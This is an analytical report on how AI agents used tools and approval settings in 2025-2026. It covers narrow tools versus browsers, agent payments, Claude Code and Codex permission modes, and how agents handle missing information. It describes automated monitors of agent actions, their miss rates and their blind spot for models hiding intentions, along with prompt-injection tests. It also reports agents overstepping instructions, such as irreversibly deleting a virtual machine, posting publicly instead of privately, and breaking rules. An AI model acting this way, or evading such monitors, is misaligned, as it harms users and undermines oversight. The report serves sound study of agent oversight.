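The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise of action tools. Stein labelled generality once per server, so every tool on a server shares the label. As a check, six people with graduate training in machine learning each labelled 100 servers, and they agreed with the language model 72 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures for the split between perception, reasoning and action were 81 per cent and 0.7. Borderline cases are easy to find. For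 example, under the language model's instructions, access to any file on a computer counted as open and access to a company's internal database counted as constrained, though the database may well hold more important information.

Downloads are also highly concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79 per cent of those on npm. If the language model mislabelled one or two of the most popular servers, the true rise could be smaller or larger than nine points, or there could be no rise at all. The level is more believable than the trend, since browser control and command lines are clearly both popular and general. Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55 per cent, but the interval runs from 50 to 100 per cent, which rules out very little.

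### Are many narrow tools better than one browser?

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how well each kind of tool works in a simulated software company, where agents had to manage projects, code, files and messages. The researchers, from Brown University and Microsoft, turned the functions of five business services into 18,505 narrow tools, nearly 17,000 of them from Microsoft's cloud platform Azure.

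No model of the time could take in 18,505 tool descriptions at once, so the researchers gave the agent a search function. The agent describes what it needs, the function returns the closest matches, and the agent picks one. The researchers compared this setup on 175 office tasks with a text-based browser and with a short list of the right tools that people had chosen in advance. Half of each task's score came from partial progress and half from finishing.

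| Model | Score with browser | Score with tool search | Score with hand-picked tools | Cost per task, browser | Cost per task, tool search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | $2.20 | $0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | $5.02 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | $14.58 | $7.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 | $0.41 | $0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 | $1.72 | $0.75 |
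| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 | $1.17 | $0.83 |

Narrow tools with search beat the browser for five of the six models, by about five points averaged across all six, and cost less for every model. A browser agent has to read whole web pages to find the button it needs, whereas a narrow tool returns only the relevant data. The strongest model gained two points and cost less than half as much to run. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with search than with the browser but improved by 16 points when people chose its tools, so its main difficulty was finding them.

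Having many tools to choose from also caused mistakes. In a third of the tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search for tools, it found one that looked relevant and used it even though this meant departing from its instructions. For example, when asked to message someone privately, it found a tool for posting to a group channel, posted there and tagged the person.

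Every agent in the test kept a command line and could run Python programs, both of which are general-purpose tools. The results are therefore less about narrow versus general tools than about whether to add narrow tools or a browser to an agent that already has a great deal of freedom. All the models date from 2025, and the browser worked only with text, so newer models that can read the screen may close some of the gap.

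On Azure itself, the three best models completed nine out of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a named resource, but only one of seven harder ones, such as repairing a broken application. They tended to assume that a problem had its most common cause, and often didn't check whether the repair had worked. GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which nobody could undo. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues didn't test agents with a browser on these tasks, so the failures aren't evidence against narrow tools in particular. They show that an agent can have a tool for every operation a system offers and still fail to work out how to use them.

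Esfandiarpoor and colleagues expect narrow tools to become the main way that language models interact with the world, but in Stein's data, downloads were shifting away from such tools. One likely reason is that somebody has to build each narrow tool first. Even in this small simulated company, two of the five services lacked full programming interfaces, and the researchers had to write some of the tools by hand. A browser works immediately on almost any website that people can use. The cheapest arrangement is probably to give an agent narrow tools for the services it uses daily and a browser for everything else, so operators who choose on cost will still end up with agents that can take a very large set of actions.

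### Software first, with finance a distant second

Software development and other IT work account for 67 per cent of the tools in Stein's collection and 90 per cent of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service come next, with 18 per cent of tools and 5 per cent of server downloads. The download figures overstate IT's lead because the download sites serve programmers, but not by much. IT tools made up about 80 per cent of use on Smithery, which also counts use of servers that run remotely.

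To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Workers surveyed for the database report how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools matched jobs of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. Few matched the most consequential jobs, and those that did tended to handle the safer parts of the work. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

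This is some reassurance, but the method rates jobs rather than individual actions. A systems administrator's job falls in the middle of the scale, yet an agent with the same tools can delete a company's live database, and Stein cites a case in which one did. Browser tools are even harder to rate. They count as software, but an agent can use one to log in to a bank, and the download figures wouldn't show that. The few high-stakes tools on public sites therefore show only the minimum that agents can affect.

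Finance is the exception, with more action tools than would be expected given its stakes. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but the number of public tools overall grew about as fast, so payment servers may not have become a larger share. Some of these servers send payments through a company such as PayPal, which can block them, while others transfer cryptocurrency directly, which nobody can easily reverse. Stein worries most about the direct cryptocurrency transfers.

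### What the leading products allow

Public tools have sometimes offered features before the big products added them. A volunteer's tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Stein notes that Anthropic built in its own version four months later and OpenAI eight months later. Stein's data end in February 2026, and the products have added a good deal since then.

According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's first general agent for ChatGPT, launched in 2025, could operate a browser, but it refused bank transfers and the user had to supervise actively while it sent an email. A later OpenAI help page described scheduled tasks, confirmation before high-impact actions, and a "watch mode" in which the user had to supervise on certain sites. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users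 to ChatGPT Work for longer jobs with several steps, and to a cloud browser.

ChatGPT can also operate programs on the user's own computer. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI brings Computer Use to ChatGPT so it can run tasks* (2026), a newsletter item summarising Business Insider, reports that OpenAI was adding this ability in August, along with an extension that lets ChatGPT control the Chrome browser. Anthropic had offered computer use since 2024. By May 2026, more than 600,000 organisations had tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, though they may not have kept using it. The newsletter reports that such agents were still slow at answering email.

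Companies can also give agents access to their private systems more easily than before. Anthropic lists over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and is testing a way to connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network. An administrator can approve a connection once, and employees then get it automatically when they first log in, based on their existing access groups.

Developers still leave some features off by default. One is Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer back to earlier activity in a user's apps and websites, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Users choose which apps and sites to include, and in business accounts an administrator has to grant access first. A user can therefore let ChatGPT operate a program without letting it see what they did there earlier.

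### Letting an agent pay

OpenAI's handling of payments shows how a company can loosen one limit while tightening another. It introduced Instant Checkout, for buying products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and had moved away from it by March 2026. In June it signed a deal with Visa. *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (Hale, 2026) described the deal as preparation for purchases by agents. On 13 November OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, shop online and pay by card.

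ChatGPT Wallet lets an AI agent make purchases without ever receiving the user's real card number. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) explains that the card network issues a token for each transaction, containing a temporary card number, security code and expiry date that work only within limits. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) describes how the user reviews the shop, items, total and card before every purchase, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI has thus combined a general-purpose shopping tool with a narrow payment tool. A dishonest website that misled the agent would still need the user's approval, and would not get a card number it could use freely.

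The wallet modestly extends what OpenAI permits compared with 2025, when its agent refused bank transfers. Card purchases are easier to dispute than bank transfers, and for now only a limited group of adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet. OpenAI says it eventually plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within set spending limits, product categories and time periods. The agent would then no longer have to ask each time, though its tools would hardly change.

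Demand for buying through agents is uncertain. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. Shops can also block agents, even those that have a browser, a card and their user's permission. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards its own assistant, Alexa.

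## How much do people let agents do without approval?

A shopping agent that asks before every purchase interrupts its user a few times a week at most, but a coding agent can take more than a hundred actions on a single instruction, and hardly anyone wants to approve them all. Developers of coding agents have therefore built a range of approval settings. They also keep detailed records of how customers use these agents, so most of the evidence on unsupervised work comes from coding. Most runs are still short, but during 2026 software took over much of the approving that people used to do.

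### From asking every time to never asking

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent has to read the code, edit some files, run tests, download a missing software package and publish the result. The table shows what happens under four common settings, with their names in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It is based on Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

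| Setting | What happens to the repair | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | The agent reads files but waits before most edits and commands | Manual | Read-only, with approval on request |
| Allow a list of actions | Edits inside the project folder go ahead; the download waits | Accept edits, or the user's own rules | Auto |
| Let software judge | A second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks some | Auto mode | Auto-review |
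| Approve everything | Nearly every action goes ahead | Bypass permissions | Full access |

The names are confusing, because OpenAI's "Auto" still sends requests to a person, while Anthropic's "auto mode" sends them to software.

OpenAI's Codex has two separate limits. The operating system enforces a sandbox, which determines which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent has to ask the user for approval. A user can turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox. Full access removes both limits, and OpenAI labels it dangerous. In Claude Code, a user's rules forbidding particular actions still apply even when the user bypasses permission prompts.

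Lists of permitted actions often allow much more than they appear to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that approves nearly everything because it covers any Python program. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and that many of those rules were just as broad.

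### What Anthropic counted

The most detailed study of how people use these settings is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses two sets of data. The first, Claude Code sessions, let the researchers follow an agent's work from start to finish, but only in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. This sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each call only in isolation. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

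Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that it fell because many new users had joined and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. A short turn doesn't necessarily mean the agent was tightly limited, since correcting one line of code is quick however much freedom the agent has.

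Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. But as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who distrust the agent probably stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, so their leaving may explain part of the rise in sessions without approval.

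On the public interface, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent probably overstates the human involvement visible to Claude, because in manual checks Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. A human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex.

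### Ten steps, then a person

Businesses that build their own agents seem to give them less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, reports that 68 per cent of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Only 86 respondents described a system in production or in a pilot, and the 68 per cent comes from the 60 of them who answered the question about steps. About 41 of those 60 systems took at most ten steps, and about 28 (47 per cent) took fewer than five. The abstract of the later conference version gives the number surveyed as 86.

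The researchers recruited respondents through industry events, an online course and their professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026.

The teams limited steps because the problems are complex, the agent's plans vary unpredictably from run to run, and long runs take too much time. The first two reasons are concerns about reliability, which respondents named as their biggest difficulty. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another writes bug reports for engineers and can't change the live system. Only one team let its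 agent explore freely, and that agent ran inside a sandbox with strict automated tests.

These results suggest more caution than Anthropic's partly because the two studies count different things. Suppose ten companies each run one agent a thousand times. Nine of the agents take five steps per run and the tenth takes 500. In a survey of systems, 90 per cent would stop within ten steps, but in a sample of tool calls, 92 per cent would come from the tenth agent. Pan and colleagues count each system once, even if it serves a million people. Anthropic's sample of calls gives the most weight to the agents that act most, and nearly half of those calls were for software engineering.

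The typical run may be about as long in Claude Code as in the business systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, reports that each instruction to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average. But Claude Code can continue past a hundred actions if the job requires it, while a fixed limit of ten steps stops an agent even when it could usefully continue. Short runs therefore have different causes, and only those in the business systems are evidence that developers deliberately restrict agents.

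### Longer and larger jobs in 2026

The June follow-up covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In an average session, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per instruction when the user seemed new to the subject and about 12 when the user seemed expert. An agent's freedom therefore depends on its instructions as well as its permissions, because a precise instruction lets it do more before it needs another. The study leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and nobody is waiting to reply. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and people probably supervise it least.

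Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an outside check, using records from companies that use the analytics firm Jellyfish. In the spring of 2026 their median turn in Claude Code lasted one minute, close to Anthropic's figure, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January peak. Some of the difference is idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another just checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also classed 83 per cent of the longest turns as lightly supervised, but a turn ends when a person steps in, so a long turn is almost bound to involve little supervision.

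People are also giving agents larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with the company, analysed the use of Codex. The share of individual users who had asked for a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than a tenth of all users ran three or more agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May, over 70 per cent of users had asked for a task that would take a person more than an hour.

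The task lengths in these figures are an automated classifier's estimates of how long a person would need. The figures count requests, and don't show how many tasks the agents finished or what approval settings people used. Still, somebody running three agents at once can't watch each one closely, so growth in parallel work probably means less supervision per agent.

### Software takes over the approving

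The biggest change of 2026 was in who approves agents' actions. In February, Claude Code users still had to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to switch auto mode on themselves when it was introduced. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations with settings for American health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. OpenAI was more cautious with customers, and in June its documentation still gave human approval as the default. But inside OpenAI, most use of the Codex desktop app was already under automatic review in April, measured by the amount of text the model processed.

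Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Instead, a separate AI model reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked its user. People therefore answered three requests instead of 720, which is in line with the company's estimate of about 200 times fewer stops.

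The fall in interruptions doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused about 90 per cent of an overeager agent's attempts to do things such as delete data or weaken security. It also doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

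Human approval may be easy to improve on. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though they reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting work. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode, which uses software to check commands, blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. They caught only six commands that auto mode had missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

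The testers had less to lose than people at work because they were using a test environment, not their own projects. A programmer responsible for a company's customer database might read requests more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people check requests more closely when the task is important and set firmer limits on sensitive data and destructive actions, but time pressure also affects how closely they check. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked. For the same reason, the "human in the loop" behind Anthropic's 73 per cent may sometimes have only clicked a button.

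Asking people to write their own rules doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested plain-language rules written by people without a professional software background. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and those who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or left the decision to an automated reviewer. In most cases of overreach, somebody had explicitly approved the action when the agent asked.

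Anthropic also compared real sessions, and software again did better than manual approval. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and if the safety system flags auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode will look safer than it is.

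The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of its 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even when users had bypassed permissions altogether, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the company's latest models worked on average. Nearly all the resistance in that test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds.

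Auto mode also weakens another check, the agent's own requests for clarification. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. Its documentation now says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The new default therefore gives people fewer chances to learn that the agent is unsure, even if it blocks dangerous commands better than they would.

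### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argued from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could loosen limits quickly without any further progress in AI.

Part of the argument compares Claude Code's longest turns with a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, while the Claude Code figure is how long the software ran. If an agent can do a five-hour human job in 20 minutes, a user who gives it the hardest job it can manage will produce a 20-minute turn. The gap would look large even though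 the agent had no unused ability, and a faster model would widen it. Anthropic itself says the two numbers are not directly comparable. Most owners also wouldn't leave a model that fails half the time alone with anything important.

Anthropic also found that turns lengthened smoothly between October and January, without jumping whenever a new model came out. This suggests that users were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had. But a jump could have been smoothed out, because people switch to a new model on different days and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average. Jellyfish did see a jump after the release of Opus 4.7, when the longest turns with that model went above 150 minutes before settling near 90, within the range of the older model.

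Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Stepping in less evidently didn't hurt results. But Anthropic also released better models in those months, so people may simply have given the agent more freedom as it improved. In that case, there would be no overhang of freedom that the agent could handle but wasn't given. The figures may also be biased, because Claude rated the success of the sessions and Anthropic, which published the result, sells Claude Code.

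A better test would keep the model the same and change only the limits. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, but these customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway. Auto mode also replaces human approval with another limit, so its results can't show how well an agent does with no limits. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3 per cent for other organisations and 16.5 per cent for individual users. They argue that such large differences would not exist if use depended only on what the model can do. This supports the idea that circumstances limit how much agents are used. However, OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and unusually suitable work, and heavier use doesn't necessarily mean less supervision.

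Coding probably has some overhang, because tests catch many mistakes and programmers can usually undo the rest, but nobody has measured its size. The case for an overhang is weaker in the business systems that Pan and colleagues studied. The teams behind those systems give up some capability for control, but they limit their agents mainly because they find them unreliable. They also have few easy ways to find out whether a looser limit would work. The team behind the insurance agent, for example, learns of the agent's mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

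## How well do agents cope with missing or hidden information?

An agent that stops less often to ask its user relies more on what it already knows and can find out alone. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that missing information is a serious problem for agents. Success rates often fell by half or more when researchers removed an important fact or left the goal unclear, and most agents carried on without asking. Wider access to files and systems would solve only part of the problem, because lack of access is only one reason information is missing.

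### Four gaps

In the earlier example, an agent has to find out why a shop's returns have risen and fix what it can. The warehouse's damage records might explain the rise, but the agent has no login for them. An administrator can grant it access, though the agent still has to find the right record.

The instruction is also unclear, since "Fix what you can" could mean rewriting a product page or dropping a supplier. Old emails might show what the manager usually wants, so wider access helps a little, but asking the manager is the surest way to find out.

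Other useful facts may not be in any file. The packers may all know that one courier drops boxes, though no one has written it down. Extra logins won't give the agent this knowledge, so someone has to tell it, or it has to follow the work long enough to notice.

An agent can only estimate some things, no matter how much access it has, such as whether a customer plans to wear a dress once and then return it.

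Researchers have mostly tested how agents handle missing facts and unclear instructions, because they can delete a sentence from a task and see what changes. Tacit knowledge is much harder to test, since writing a scoring key for it requires writing the knowledge down.

### Taking facts out of a task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, contains 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own jobs. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work by models and human experts. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases. But the prompts gave the full context of each task, which real requests often don't.

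In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the context. The paper charts the drop but doesn't state its size, and the experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the main results. Some of the missing data was presumably still in the files, in which case part of the drop reflects poor searching. Graders may also have marked down the format of some results even though the prompt no longer specified one.

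Even the full version leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* similarly notes that the tasks are self-contained, with no messy environment to navigate. A high score therefore shows little about how well a model would work when first deployed at a real company.

To measure the effect of missing information, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two facts from tasks that agents could already do. In some runs, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the deleted facts. The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

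| Model | All facts | One removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Part of the drop comes from how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models in the table could solve, and they chose half of the altered tasks because agents had failed them every time without the missing fact. The results when models could ask for the missing facts are more informative. Every model did better, but none got back to its original score, even though the simulated user had the facts and was always available.

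### Newer models, same weakness

None of the models in those two studies is newer than 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with four harnesses. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules were vague or missing. An agent succeeded only if it finished the job and followed the rules of the complete version. The table gives percentages from 20,160 runs.

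| What was unclear | Finished | Finished within the rules | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context vague | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules vague | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Missing rules are the most worrying case for an agent's owner. The agents finished as often as with full information but broke a rule every time, and an owner who checked only the finished work would notice nothing wrong. This result is partly due to the study's design, because the scoring applied rules that the agents had never seen, and the researchers had added tools that broke them. A human contractor would have broken some of these rules too, though a careful worker might guess others, such as not opening files of credentials.

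The results for unclear goals are too harsh in a different way. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as having failed. The last column corrects for this by giving each run that contained a question the agent's average score with full information. Success still stays below 37 per cent, mainly because most runs contained no question.

Whether vague instructions do more harm than missing ones seems to depend on whether someone answers the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to notice. Huang and colleagues found that missing goals did more harm than vague ones when questions went unanswered, but estimated that they did less harm when questions were answered.

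The two GPT models succeeded most often with full information but least often, on average, on the incomplete versions of the tasks. Allowing for answered questions did not change that order. The weakness found in 2025 models was still present in strong models in 2026. It may be smaller in the strongest models, but Huang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which they used to polish their text, or any Claude or Gemini models.

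### Do agents ask, and do they ask well?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models asked for help when given a tool for doing so. Each did 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Even a perfect agent might not ask every time, because it could sometimes infer the missing fact. But the questions also came late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through a run and Sonnet halfway through, by which time either could have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

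*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked the question itself. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to seek clarification. Wider access to information can therefore make an unclear instruction more dangerous, because the agent finds enough material to produce a plausible answer to the wrong question.

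Earlier tests found much the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which ten models asked too few questions and did worse as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for their tools. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions rather than to judge when they need more information. The harness also affects how often agents ask questions. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents did so in 27 per cent of incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with about 9 to 11 per cent in the other three.

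Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask more questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer, so it favours questions that get useful information. The second rewards or penalises the model according to whether the request was ambiguous. If companies adopt training like this, the 2025 figures on how often models ask could quickly become outdated.

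### When is a question worth the interruption?

Suppose a manager tells an agent to email "last month's" lamp customers about a fault. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the phrase means the previous calendar month and a 20 per cent chance that it means the past 30 days. Using the wrong list would cost the company £60 in corrections and phone calls. Asking would cost £4 of the manager's time.

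If the agent acts on the more likely reading, its expected loss is 0.2 × £60 = £12. A question that gets a clear answer costs £4, so asking saves £8 on average.

More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

With these numbers, the agent should ask unless it is at least 93.3 per cent sure. If a mistake cost only £15, the expected loss from acting would be £3 and the agent should send the email. If the email contained a refund offer that the company had to honour, and sending it to the wrong list would cost £2,000, the agent should ask unless it was 99.8 per cent sure.

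By the same sum, a vague question can be worse than none. If it has only a one-in-four chance of getting a usable answer, it saves 0.25 × £12 = £3 on average but still costs £4. Overconfidence leads agents to ask too few questions. An agent that is 97 per cent sure when it should be 80 per cent sure will put the expected loss at £1.80, less than the £4 cost of asking, and send the email.

Pu and colleagues similarly describe an ideal agent as one that asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking, such as interruption, delay and lost trust. They leave the full calculation to future work. Estimating L is the hard part in practice, since an agent may have no idea how much a mistake would harm the company. An operator can help by telling it which actions would do serious harm if done wrong. The agent can also reduce L, for example by saving the email as a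 draft so that the manager can correct the list before anyone receives it.

### Hidden rules and unstated hazards

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask and must learn by experiment. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid game in which an agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. Some tiles follow hidden rules. For example, a tile may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, but turn into a hazard if the agent is low on energy and another hazard is nearby. The agent can use energy to see further or reveal hidden squares.

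With 50 games at each size, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on both the 6 × 6 grid (50 per cent) and the 10 × 10 grid (38 per cent). GPT-5.2's win rate fell from 48 per cent on the 6 × 6 grid to 26 per cent on the 10 × 10 grid. The four stronger models did most of their looking early and then mainly moved around. Of these, GPT-5 mini looked the most at the start and its wins took the fewest steps, but it won fewer games than the other three on the two smaller grids.

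These scores don't isolate the effect of hidden information, because the game also includes false readings, failed moves and rules that change partway through. With fifty games, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, which is too few to support surprising results such as GPT-5.2 doing better with frequent teleporting. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A different procedure might also help, such as the one in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), where the model alternates between gathering observations and revising its plan.

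This problem is more dangerous for household robots. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 simulated household tasks involving risks such as fire, flooding and broken objects. When the instructions stated the safety rules, GPT-5 mini completed 36 per cent of the tasks safely if it could go straight to any object and 24 per cent if it had to search for objects, a difference of three tasks. Without the rules, GPT-5 mini completed no task safely, and the best model, o4-mini, completed about 1 per cent safely, down from 28 per cent with them.

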